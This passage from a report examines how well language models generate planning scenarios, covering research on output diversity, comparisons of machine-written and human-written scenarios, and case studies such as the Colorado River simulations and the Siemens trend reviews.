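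In tests on ten models, verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, as measured by embedding similarity. One request was for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In three ordinary answers, a woman called Elara vanished from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

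Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Type of text | One per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The gain for stories is much smaller than the embedding scores might suggest. For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities added little on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the correct ones when asked to list them all and 87 per cent with verbalized sampling. A smaller Llama model covered 92 per cent when asked to list them all and 94 per cent with verbalized sampling.

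The probabilities describe how likely a model is to give each answer, not how likely a scenario is to happen.

**Telling the model what it has already written** works on the same principle. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared making separate requests with asking for all the answers at once and with asking for them one at a time while showing the model its earlier answers. The last two methods gave more varied answers of similar quality.

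This becomes harder with thousands of scenarios. The bus company's 3,240 stories contain about 1.6 million words, so the company would probably have to show the model one-line summaries instead, which would total about 50,000 words. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* warns that methods designed for a small set of answers start to produce repeated answers in long searches, and proposes a different way of selecting the text as the model writes.

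**Assigned viewpoints** divide the work in advance, as the bus company did when it told the model whose point of view to take. *SimpleStrat* tests a similar method, which splits the possible answers into groups and then samples from each group. It was a response to behaviour like that of a model that chose rock 99 times out of 100 in rock, paper, scissors. On questions with several right answers, it covered up to five times as many of them. *Intent Factored Generation* has the model first choose a few keywords or a summary, with plenty of randomness, and then write the full text with less randomness. For scenarios, the model would pick the storyline before writing the story, which seems better than relying on random word choices to produce a new storyline.

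Another way to reduce repetition is to change the language in which a model reasons before it answers. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned in a language picked at random from about 100. Over 200 samples, it kept producing new answers for longer than when it reasoned in any single language tested.

The evidence on **mixing models** is divided. Jiang and colleagues warn that it may add little, since models from different companies gave very similar answers, and Hamilton and Mimno's four models shared nearly all their favourite words. But Matthews and Hamilton found habits specific to one family of models. The word "plea" appeared in 26 to 53 per cent of poems by Google's Gemma models and in at most 2 per cent of any other model's. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* also found that different models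 favoured different valid answers. Using several models will probably dilute the quirks of each one, but it won't remove the habits they share.

### New wording for the same ideas

Most of these gains are measured by embedding scores or word counts, which can rise without any new storylines. To check for this, Tan and colleagues also sorted the maths problems by what a student has to do. They tried verbalized sampling and a prompt asking for 20 answers that reflected different values. In GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these prompts reduced overlap in wording by 34 per cent and embedding similarity by 28 per cent, averaged over the maths problems and essay comments.

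The kinds of problem changed less. Across all the models, the share of problems that only ask for a calculation fell from 81 to 64 per cent, about halfway to the human set's 49 per cent. But problems that ask students to analyse someone's reasoning, or to connect two ways of showing the same thing, had each made up less than 1 per cent of the models' problems and stayed almost as rare.

Some of the apparent variety came only from new names and numbers. When Tan and colleagues replaced these with labels, the improvement in the variety of maths wording shrank by a quarter to a half.

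*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, with tasks such as designing an irrigation system or a political campaign. Three of the prompts were based on scenario building, and others on brainstorming and engineering methods. All of these produced more novel ideas than plain requests. Short instructions to be wild or unconventional often did better than prompts that led the model through an elaborate method. But the five models' ideas were still similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology, which would be a serious bias in a set of scenarios.

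Thennal and Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor changing the temperature made their stories meaningfully more varied. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* gives one reason. At a higher temperature, the models changed the wording and framing of a text but still wrote about the same person.

### Counts made on scenarios

Few researchers have counted repetition in scenarios. In one small example, nine of Barnett and colleagues' ten scenarios about well-being dealt with mental harm. The largest count in this report comes from Kozachek's *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2023). Kozachek collected 1,080 one-sentence scenarios about Europe from public institutions' reports, then had each model write 1,080 of its own, 30 for each combination of 12 topics and three dates.

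| Source | Average length in characters | Different words in the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 148 | 4,002 |
| GPT-3, trained further on the human scenarios | 162 | 2,834 |
| GPT-3.5 | 135 | 2,331 |
| GPT-4 | 128 | 2,261 |

Sentence length doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-3's sentences were longer than the human ones and still contained fewer distinct words. But the human scenarios came from 238 reports with many authors, whose vocabulary would vary even if they all described the same future.

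Asked about ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-4 wrote each time that renewable hydrogen had become an important source of energy. GPT-3.5 gave exactly the same sentence for all three years. If the same happened with the bus company's template, changing the date would add no new storylines, and its 3,240 stories would contain 12 storylines instead of 36.

These models are now very old, and one sentence is too short to describe much of how events unfold. A current model that reasons before it writes would probably distinguish 2030 from 2050 much better. None of the studies above counted the storylines in thousands of full-length scenarios written by a current model, so there is no good estimate of how many different futures such a set contains.

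A planner could run that test fairly cheaply, since Hamilton and Mimno generated 20,000 stories for $180. The bus company could have people sort a random sample of 200 scenarios by storyline, then change the prompt and have them sort another 200. If the effective number of storylines stays about the same, the new prompt has mostly changed the wording.

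## Side-by-side comparisons of machine-made and human-made scenarios

Counting storylines measures how much a model repeats itself, but not whether people would have written better scenarios. A few research teams have compared machine-made and human-made scenarios directly or had people judge machine-made ones. Most of these teams used older models, so their scores are partly out of date, but some of the faults they found also appeared in newer models.

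One of the larger comparisons used the Futures Wheel, a method for tracing knock-on effects. A group writes a development in the middle of a page, asks what would happen next, writes the answers around it, and then asks the same question about each answer. If the bus company wrote "city-wide road charges" in the middle, a first-order consequence might be fuller buses, a second-order consequence that older passengers stop travelling at busy times, and a third-order consequence that councillors begin to doubt the case for a subsidy.

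In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had software do this for four AI products: a chatbot companion, a toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app for people considering assisted dying, which exists only as a concept. Each run had four steps.

1. The researchers set up six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which they call agents, and gave each an attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". In a pilot without attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the final consequences were risks.
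2. Each agent listed first-order consequences, then second-order ones, then consequences for society as a whole. It never saw the other agents' answers.
3. Each agent sorted its own final consequences into risks and benefits.
4. Another model removed duplicate risks.

The team did this 30 times for each product. For the human version, they recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople online, who each filled in Futures Wheels alone. Thirty-six of the 84 could ask an AI for ideas. The team sorted their answers and removed duplicates in the same way. Then 170 experts rated the agents' risks and a different 120 rated the human ones, without knowing the source.

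| | Agents | People without AI | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different risks per product | 27 to 47 in an average run | Experts 7 to 17, laypeople 14 to 20 | Experts 23 to 32, laypeople 13 to 23 |
| Share that raters judged systemic, meaning that they affect society widely | 93% | 12% to 43%, apart from one group at 100% | 43% to 63% |
| Novelty and originality, out of 5 | 2.6 to 3.2 | Mostly 1 to 2.3 | Mostly 1 to 2.3 |

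The 93 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the agents were told in advance roughly what the raters would look for. Their instructions for the last round included a definition of a systemic consequence based on EU rules on AI, and the raters' cards also showed an EU-based definition. Seven senior specialists, the only people who rated both sets, judged about 75 per cent of the agents' risks systemic. They disagreed with one another, and for the assisted-dying app one specialist's figure was 58 per cent and another's was 92 per cent.

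### Plausibility

Raters found the agents' risks fairly plausible, with averages from 3.73 out of 5 for the assisted-dying app to 3.81 for the toy. In Barnett and colleagues' study, readers gave GPT-4's stories a similar score, 3.94. Fröhling and colleagues report that raters thought the human-written risks were more likely and more severe. But raters also found those risks much less novel, and people believe familiar risks more easily.

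In 2023, Kozachek tested whether experts could tell machine-written scenarios from human-written ones. Forty-two specialists in foresight, AI and language software classified 20 of the one-sentence scenarios about Europe without knowing the source. On a normalised scale, human-written sentences scored higher for "machine" (21.0) than for "human" (11.2). GPT-4's sentences scored 19.2 for "human", and those from GPT-3, which Kozachek had trained on the human scenarios, scored 19.3.

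The experts seem to have noticed a difference between the human and machine sentences but mistaken which were which. Kozachek concluded that they couldn't tell the difference, but if they had been guessing, both sets should have received similar scores. The human sentences were condensed extracts from long official reports, which may have made them read like machine output. Seeming human is also a poor measure of a scenario's quality. The version of GPT-3 that seemed most human left 252 of its 1,080 sentences unfinished, compared with 31 for GPT-4.

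*Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, 2024) compares expert and GPT-4 ratings of scenarios rather than scenario texts. The expert ratings came from a 2021 Delphi study, a method in which experts separately rate and comment on a set of statements, usually over several rounds. Twenty experts, including office planners, architects, futurists and science fiction authors, rated 23 short scenarios about the office of the future, such as one in which commuters hold team meetings in self-driving cars. Two years later, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the same scenarios in the role of each of the 20 experts. The scale ran from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely).

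| | 20 human experts | GPT-4 playing 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | +0.32 | +0.58 |
| Average distance of a scenario's mean rating from neutral | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Average standard deviation of the ratings for one scenario | 1.13 | 0.47 |
| Number of "very unlikely" ratings | 41 | 1 |

GPT-4's average leaned the same way as the human average on 18 of the 23 scenarios, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.64. Telling the model more about the study lowered the correlation to 0.45. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to imitate each expert by name, the correlation between individual experts and their imitations was only 0.11.

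So GPT-4 could roughly reproduce the panel's average opinion but not the opinions of its members. For a planner, the narrow spread of its ratings may be the bigger loss. If half a panel thinks a scenario very likely and the other half thinks it very unlikely, the disagreement is worth discussing, and a simulated panel like this one would probably not show it. Nobody can yet check whose ratings were more accurate, because the scenarios are set in the 2030s.

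In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents at work, an AI judge also rated scenarios as more plausible but less useful than people did. Workers gave 450 risk scenarios an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.70 for usefulness, while the judge's averages were 4.81 and 3.38. The judge and the workers differed most on novelty. Some of the gap may come from differences in the scenarios they rated, since the judge rated the whole collection and the workers only part of it.

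The researchers checked the judge against a second model, which put scenarios in the same broad plausibility band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9 per cent of the time. But the average score was 4.81, so almost every score must have been positive, which left little room for disagreement.

### Novelty

The agents beat people on novelty in the Futures Wheel study, but they scored only around the middle of the scale. They scored highest on the griefbot and lowest on the chatbot companion, a product many people already use. Fröhling and colleagues themselves think language models mostly recombine risks that somebody has already anticipated. That can still be useful, since one specialist mentioned a few risks that "I never thought about in this way", and several were glad not to start from a blank page.

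Mueller and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three more interesting and speculative versions of each of ten office scenarios. Two researchers scored the 30 results for innovativeness from −2 to +2, and the average was 0.3. They agreed that eight of the 30 were at least innovative, including two that were very innovative. Many of the others were obvious variations. About one usable idea in four is a decent rate when each takes seconds to produce, as long as somebody has time to read them all.

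The researchers also gave 70 per cent of these versions a higher likelihood rating than the experts had given the originals. This is odd because the versions were supposed to be more speculative, although different people rated the two sets.

In the same study, the experts were better than GPT-4 at challenging a scenario's assumptions. GPT-4 explained every rating, in 35 words on average, while the experts commented only about a quarter of the time and much more briefly. One scenario imagined that young office workers would turn away from digital technology. An office planner's reply gave the organisers a claim to debate: "The latest available technology will always be used!" GPT-4, playing the same planner, mostly justified its score, saying that the idea was interesting but could make work less efficient.

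In *The Time Machine*, Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues (2025) tested a program of the same name, which writes scenarios with GPT-4, in six workshops with 222 participants. Most participants had some training in innovation but not necessarily in scenario planning. Groups of four to six people wrote a hypothesis about the future and chose up to four of 80 cards describing major trends. The program turned these into a scenario and a list of challenges. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the scenario had generated debate and whether it had contributed new ideas.

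With suitable prompts, more than 70 per cent of the scenarios led to debate, and more than half contributed new ideas. Both figures are hard to interpret because the researchers had no human-written scenarios for comparison. The participants knew that software had written the text, and people who join a three-hour workshop about the future will probably debate any scenario they are given. The participants had also supplied the hypothesis, so some of the content was their own. The trials do show that non-experts could use a 2023 model to produce scenarios worth discussing.

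*IdeaTaste* (2026), a more recent study, tested a related task, writing research proposals. Agents running on six language models, four of them released in 2026, wrote the proposals, and human raters scored a sample alongside real papers from the same year. The agents' proposals scored lower than the papers on six of the eight measures. Results for scenarios might differ.

### Difference within the set and consistency

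The agents in the Futures Wheel study covered a wider range of topics than the people. Fröhling and colleagues sorted every risk into one of six categories: political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal. Social risks made up 86 per cent of the human-written risks for the chatbot and 89 per cent for the griefbot, and people listed no political or economic risks for any product. Social risks made up between 42 and 78 per cent of the agents' risks, and the agents listed five political risks for the assisted-dying app.

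However, the agents' output included no environmental risks. Both specialists who reviewed the toy pointed out that it would add to electronic waste. In earlier trial runs, GPT-5 had produced about 50 per cent more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but almost none of them were environmental. Meta's Llama 3.3 had the same gap. A stronger model or one from another company would therefore not have fixed the problem.

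More runs wouldn't have fixed it either, because the mix of topics was nearly the same every time and the number of different risks and benefits stopped growing after about 20 runs, or roughly 2,000 consequences. The researchers suggest asking about each category by name, which would probably add more than further runs beyond that point.

Even the agents' count of different risks includes many repeats. The researchers list 31 representative risks for the griefbot, and seven of them are about mental health services, such as too much demand, higher costs and worse treatment. When they checked the duplicate filter on one run, it had removed only two of 27 risks. Someone sorting by storyline might count the seven as one or two, which would narrow the agents' lead, although the human lists may contain repeats too.

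None of these comparisons rated internal consistency, which a scenario needs but a list of separate risks doesn't. The list for the chatbot companion includes both a worldwide stall in digital health technology and worldwide dependence on AI for emotional support. Anyone turning the list into scenarios would have to work out whether both could happen in the same scenario.

### Relevance to the client

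The specialists in the Futures Wheel study rejected some of the risks the agents proposed, such as data breaches, because they would apply to any AI product. They rejected others because the product was unlikely to cause them. For example, one specialist doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse.

The specialists also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. Others raised children's grief when a company discontinues a toy, griefbots that take over funeral arrangements, and a grey market in drugs around the assisted-dying app. A company could act on each of these much more easily than on "weakened societal stability", one of the agents' outcomes for the chatbot.

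Participants in the Time Machine trials complained that the scenarios were too optimistic about technology, and many wanted them set nearer to the present. Ferrer i Picó and colleagues added settings for location and optimism, with mixed results. The scenarios worked better when a group started with a specific policy, product or service, so the bus company would probably get more useful scenarios by starting with "we replace 80 buses in 2028" than with "city transport in 2040".

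In *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, Spaniol and Rowland (2023) reflected on their early experience with ChatGPT. They argued that its scenarios cost almost nothing, but that their usefulness depends largely on the user's skill in getting the right raw material out of it.

### Scenarios that people mass-produced

People also write generic scenarios, especially in a hurry. In the first half of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, consultants, think tanks and others published hundreds of scenarios about COVID-19. Cairns and Wright complained in *A reflection on the mass production of scenarios in response to COVID-19* (2020) that the scenarios had little connection to the communities they described.

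*The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) tested the criticism on 213 scenarios from 43 publications. Wright was one of the original critics, but the two people who classified the scenarios worked independently and didn't know about the criticism.

| Feature | Share of the 213 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders wrote it, without the organisations concerned | 77% |
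| Decision-makers from the affected field took part | 12% |
| It addresses a general audience | 66% |
| It describes a single moment or short period | 85% |
| It is simple, such as one paragraph or a few bullet points | 83% |

The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research and forecasting company, published 48 of the scenarios. Their most frequent words included "countries", "global" and "oil". In the 25 scenarios that decision-makers helped produce, frequent words included "port", "patients", "students" and "Glasgow". Publications most often contained three scenarios, typically a best case, a worst case and something in between.

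Only 16 of the 43 publications suggested what readers should do. Crawford and Wright give this as 7.5 per cent of their data, but that figure is 16 publications divided by 213 scenarios. The share of publications is 37 per cent, which is still low but much less damning.

The human-written scenarios therefore had several of the faults that specialists found in the agents' risks, which suggests that AI isn't the only cause. Haste may not be the main cause either. More than half of the scenarios involved some group work, so many of the writers found time to meet each other, but they rarely met the people they were writing about. If this lack of contact with the client is the problem, a company could improve a machine-made set by involving its own managers, without losing much speed.

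This evidence has limits too. Crawford and Wright had no comparison group of scenarios that people had written slowly, so they couldn't isolate the effect of speed. They asked organisations for unpublished scenarios, but these made up less than a fifth of their collection. Consultants publish general scenarios partly to attract business, while the ones they write for a single client usually stay private.

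### Weaknesses in the comparisons

In the Futures Wheel study, each rater scored between 12 and 18 risks, one at a time. Raters could have given high marks to all seven risks about mental health services, and the average wouldn't have shown that they were nearly identical. Rating scenarios one at a time therefore favours a generator that writes the same good scenario over and over. The study also used separate groups of raters, so part of any gap between the agents and people could come from one group of raters being stricter than the other.

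Writing style may also have affected the scores. The agents used policy-report phrases such as "regulatory fragmentation", while some laypeople wrote sentences like "People could die". The words "global" and "widespread" appear throughout the agents' lists and may sway someone deciding whether a risk affects society widely.

Comparisons of fiction have a similar problem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports on research in which readers rated AI-written stories higher on average for quality and engagement than human-written ones, but preferred stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. Hiding the source, as Fröhling and colleagues did, addresses the bias toward supposed human authorship but not any advantage from polished prose.

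The human side of the comparisons was also fairly weak. Fröhling and colleagues' experts worked alone, without a client or colleagues to argue with. Kozachek used single sentences removed from the context of their original reports, and Mueller and colleagues' experts often left no comments. Beating these baselines doesn't show that a machine can beat a good workshop. But the comparisons didn't always use the strongest models either. Fröhling and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini over GPT-5 partly because GPT-5 cost roughly 75 times as much per run.

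Each team also used its own scale, so nobody can compare scores across studies with much confidence. Curnin and colleagues have a method for judging crisis scenarios and have tested whether different raters agree when using it. The method could provide a common scale for at least that field.

The bus company could run a fairer test itself by giving the same brief to a workshop and a current model, then having one editor rewrite both sets of scenarios in the same style. Managers who don't know the source would read each set of five as a whole, judge how much its stories differ from one another, and write down which plan they would now choose.

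## Reports from organisations that have used AI for scenarios

The comparisons so far score the scenarios but stop before anyone has to choose a plan. Most of what we know about that choice comes from case reports, usually by people who worked on the projects. The best-documented case with thousands of futures relied on a simulation. The organisations below that used language models to write scenarios each ended up with eight or fewer.

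### Thousands of futures for the Colorado River

The longest record comes from the Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs the big dams on the Colorado River. Some 40 million people in seven states depend on the river. *As #ColoradoRiver negotiations near a critical deadline* (Jenkins, 2025) describes how the agency stopped trying to forecast the river's flow.

The states divided up the Colorado River in 1922, assuming it carried 16.4 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The flow has since fallen by about 20 per cent. When the states negotiated rules for sharing shortages between 2005 and 2007, the Bureau of Reclamation's modellers calculated how likely each option was to succeed. They hoped climate models would improve these estimates, but one set of projections ran from less than 5 million acre-feet a year to more than 45 million. The top of that range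 is twice the flow of 1983, when a flood nearly destroyed one of the main dams.

In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation and the seven Colorado River Basin states began a study of the river up to 2060, and brought in RAND to apply robust decision making. The Bureau's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) explains how the team built 23,508 futures.

| Source of the river flows | Flow sequences | Futures |
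|---|---|---|
| Measurements from the past century | 103 | 1,236 |
| Reconstructions of nearly 1,250 years, based on tree rings | 1,244 | 14,928 |
| A blend of the two | 500 | 6,000 |
| Climate models | 112 | 1,344 |
| Total | 1,959 | 23,508 |

The team combined each flow sequence with six scenarios of future water demand and two sets of rules for running the largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, after 2026. The demand scenarios were ordinary ones, such as one with slow economic growth and another with greater concern for the environment, so the 23,508 futures contained only six descriptions of society. A model then simulated 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users month by month.

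About 64 per cent of the futures used the tree-ring record and 6 per cent used climate models, simply because the tree rings supplied more sequences. The Bureau warned readers not to treat the results as probabilities and said they were more useful for comparing strategies.

For measures such as the level of Lake Mead, officials saw charts of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each year, so they didn't have to look at the futures one by one. The team defined about 100 measures, from salinity to the number of days suitable for boating, and drew 30 headline measures from them.

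Using scenario discovery, the team found that Lake Mead was in danger of dropping below 1,000 feet above sea level if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record contained such conditions. Someone could have proposed a repeat of a past drought without a computer, but the simulations gave officials specific figures to watch for.

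The study then tested four packages of projects such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. One focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third combined all the projects in the first two, and a fourth kept only the projects they had in common. In the model, a simulated manager checked the reservoirs and recent flows every year and started the next project on the list when they fell below a set level. Running the current system and all four packages through every future takes 5 × 23,508 = 117,540 simulations, which fits the "over 100,000" reported in the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New Generation Water Planners Confronts Change Along Colorado River*.

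In the futures where supply declined, the reliability package and the combined package did most to keep Lake Mead from running critically low, and they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost about $5 billion and protected the lake less well. In many futures, none of the four packages was enough. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) similarly reported as its main finding that the basin would face shortages in many plausible scenarios.

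Circle of Blue's *Major Federal Study Sets Foundation for Colorado River Basin's Future* reported that the Bureau didn't rank the projects or recommend any. In 2013 the Bureau started a process called Moving Forward to discuss them, and the states later developed some of the projects that looked worthwhile in most futures. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit says that the study and what people did afterwards "prove" the value of such data for focusing decision-makers. "Prove" is too strong, because some of those projects would probably have gone ahead anyway during a long drought.

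In follow-up work in 2015, Bloom reintroduced probabilities, estimating that the projects would probably be insufficient if a severe decline in supply had about a 30 per cent chance. In that case the states would need bigger changes, such as water markets.

### What the negotiators did with the futures

Jenkins reports that RAND's explanations baffled the states' water managers when the Bureau brought the researchers to meetings in 2012. Carly Jerla, who led the Bureau's modelling team, doubts that even her colleagues understood the method at the time. The partnership with RAND ended after the study, but the Bureau's modellers kept working on the approach.

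They connected their river model to Borg, a search program that creates rules for running reservoirs, tests them, and combines the best ones into new rules. In 2017 it found rules for Lake Mead that outperformed the ones the states had negotiated ten years earlier. It also produced some absurd rules. When the team set it to make shortages as rare as possible, its rules delayed cuts until the lake was too low to release water. In the model, Arizona, California and Nevada then lost six million acre-feet at once, about as much as they take from the river in a year. The Bureau and the states eventually wrote their own rules and used Borg's as a benchmark.

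In November 2023 the Bureau put a version of the software online so that water agencies, tribes and environmental groups could test their proposals against 8,400 possible futures for the river. Users decide how much they care about reservoir levels, water deliveries or native fish, and compare proposals on a chart. Nolie Templeton, an analyst at the agency that supplies Phoenix, says the method has drawn attention to thresholds at which somebody needs to act. She adds that the answer for a proposal is never yes or no, only "It depends." Laura Lamdin, an engineer at the agency that supplies urban Southern California, values being able to test ideas quickly while people craft strategies by hand.

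The sets have become smaller since then. McNeece (2026) reports in *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators* that the Bureau's draft plan of January 2026 used 1,200 futures. For the final plan, the modellers ran each option on 400 flow sequences (RiverWare, 2026). These totals don't all count the same thing, since the 2012 figure also multiplied the flows by demand and operating rules. Counting flow sequences alone, the final plan used about a fifth of the 1,959 in the 2012 study. The modellers chose the 400 to test a broad range of conditions systematically, which probably matters more than taking a larger number from whatever records were available.

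*Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Reclamation judges each option in the draft by how well it holds up across these flows and by the flows in which it is likely to fail. Elsewhere in the draft, the Bureau says that it expects the river to become drier, but that scientists don't agree on how to assign probabilities to the possible flows.

None of this had produced an agreement by late January 2026, when McNeece wrote that the talks had bogged down. The states disagree about what the law requires of each of them, and a simulation can show how large a cut might be but not who must accept it. The officials quoted by Jenkins seem to understand the dangers better than before. But nobody can tell how much the simulations helped, because there were no parallel talks about the same river in which the negotiators had only a forecast.

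### Two planning cycles at Siemens

Siemens Professional Education, the German company's training organisation, has run a regular review of trends since 2019. In a 2026 study in the journal *Futures*, René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt compared the 2023 review, which people did without AI, with the 2025 review, which they did with generative AI. The study covers the groundwork for scenarios, because the review produces a list of trends and some proposed initiatives rather than the scenarios themselves.

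| | 2023, without AI | 2025, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to draft a profile of one trend | About 3.5 hours | About 1.25 hours |
| Outside reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |

The team analysed more than five times as many reports but listed only 19 per cent more trends. Trend reports probably repeat one another a lot. The team also required two independent sources for each trend. This rule helps to keep out invented trends, but it also removes any trend that only one writer has noticed, which might be exactly what a planner wants. People chose all the reports, so the AI tools had no chance to find unusual sources.

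At Siemens, routine work in the early phases of the review fell by roughly half, while spending on outside advice and software rose moderately. The whole review took as long as before because Siemens ties it to its yearly planning and nobody tried to shorten it.

The number of priority initiatives doubled, which might mean that the team found more good ideas or that it became less selective. One participant complained that with more options, everything starts to look relevant.

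The new order of work may have mattered more than the time saved. In 2025 the team had AI suggest initiatives early on, then asked 57 experts to challenge them in interviews, whereas previously the initiatives had come after the interviews. The experts could therefore spend their time criticising specific proposals, but people who start from a list may be less likely to think of something that isn't on it.

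Participants didn't accept the AI's suggestions as legitimate until experts had debated them. They also found the trend profiles more consistent than before but short on Siemens-specific information. Szuppa works for the organisation, which gave the researchers good access but also makes the study partly a self-assessment. The researchers don't claim that AI caused all the differences. Two years had passed, and a team that had already done several reviews might have become faster without AI.

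### Faster scenarios for governments

*Human Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, describes a pilot in which an Australian state government used language models to help write scenarios. A summary from Queensland University of Technology, *Outsmarting uncertainty*, lists much larger savings than those at Siemens. Staff hours fell by 60 to 70 per cent and the cost of producing the scenarios by about 60 per cent. Software that recognises passages with the same meaning cut the manual work of extracting material from documents by 95 per cent. The project produced eight scenarios instead of the traditional four.

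How impressive this is depends on the exercise it replaced. QUT says that scenario planning often takes 12 to 18 months, but the UK government's basic sessions take about a working day, so a department that would otherwise have held one of those couldn't save nearly as much time. QUT also presents the doubling of scenarios as an increase in diversity. Language models often repeat themselves, so somebody should sort the eight scenarios by storyline before accepting that claim. QUT isn't neutral, since the same page invites organisations to contact its team for help with using AI.

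*Instant Scenarios* is an account by two staff members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, who each had a strategy meeting coming up and no time for a normal scenario exercise. They spent about half the available time listing their objectives, the partners they dealt with, and outside factors such as elections. They then gave the lists to a chatbot and prompted it for possible disruptions, then four contrasting stories, and finally two questions that each story raised for their strategy. The research and writing took minutes instead of the usual weeks.

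The two authors warn that such scenarios suit informal discussions among colleagues who know they are fictional, and that they would need a thorough review before being used in official publications. They suggest using the scenarios in briefing notes or to start conversations, but don't describe a decision that changed as a result. Still, the realistic alternative was to go into those meetings with no scenarios. A mediocre set could easily be better than none, even if a good workshop would produce better ones.

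### A day with ChatGPT in Borås

In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tested whether managers would feel that AI-written scenarios were their own. They worked with a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, that wanted to plan its future recycling system. Ten members of its management team attended a one-day workshop.

1. The managers split into two groups. Each read a scenario that the researchers had made in advance with ChatGPT 3.5, and discussed what it would mean for the company.
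2. Each group then made its own scenario from a table of seven themes, such as product design, sorting and energy prices, by choosing one possible development for each.
3. A facilitator turned the choices into prompts, and ChatGPT wrote the drafts while the managers listened to a presentation.
4. The groups discussed the new scenarios, and the facilitators used their notes as a basis for the company's strategy work.

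Five of the themes had two possible developments and two had three, so the table allows 2⁵ × 3² = 288 combinations. The managers considered four of them. The software could have written all 288, but there was time for only a few in the workshop.

The drafts mostly turned the managers' choices into sentences. In one draft, ChatGPT gave a positive account of developments that some managers considered bad, which started a useful argument. The discussions also produced specific ideas, such as that in a future where private companies handle most waste, the managers' company should get better at leading networks of partners and focus less on producing energy. Persson and colleagues don't report whether the company later did so.

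Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks, rating statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT added value to the process and the results | 4.3 |
| The workshop gave me new perspectives on the future | 4.0 |
| Creating a scenario gave me a feeling of ownership | 3.8 |
| The method was clear and easy to understand | 3.5 |

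These are decent scores, but no group wrote scenarios without AI for comparison. The managers were also new to this kind of planning, so an ordinary workshop might have given them new perspectives too. One of the six remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios they had worked on.

Ownership can also be a problem if it makes people favour their own story. Persson and colleagues think this didn't happen, because only half of the six respondents chose the scenario they had helped to create as the best picture of the future. But each manager had helped to create one of the four scenarios, so if they had picked at random, you would expect only a quarter to choose their own. Six answers are far too few to be sure whether the higher share reflects bias.

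### What 167 practitioners say

Published cases are probably more successful than average, since few organisations write up a failed experiment, but a survey can also reach people whose projects were less impressive. For the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), the Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 people from 55 countries who do this kind of planning in government, business, universities and civil society. Two-thirds already used AI in this work. Of these, 69 per cent used it to analyse or group trends, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent to look for early signs of change.

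Most of the practitioners used AI only for simple research tasks, and it sped up their work by about 10 to 15 per cent, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the Australian pilot. The gap probably exists both because a custom-built process saves much more time than a chatbot does and because people tend to write about the projects with the largest savings.

Saving time was by far the most common benefit, named by 39 per cent of the users. Only 12 per cent named new ideas, 10 per cent better scenario development, and 7 per cent better quality or scope. When they described their reservations, 30 per cent mentioned unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output, and about 10 per cent mentioned bias, including the models' dependence on English-language, Western and historical sources.

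Of those who had used AI in this work, 43 per cent called it highly useful or essential, compared with 16 per cent of those who hadn't. Using AI may have made people more positive about it, but the survey can't show this because people who expect a tool to be useful are also more likely to try it.

The respondents came from three professional networks and judged their own work. None of the figures measure whether a client or a minister made a better decision. The closest figures are for expectations about the next five years, with 22 per cent of AI users and 11 per cent of non-users expecting AI to make this kind of planning a much bigger part of decision-making.

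### What managers lose when they receive finished scenarios

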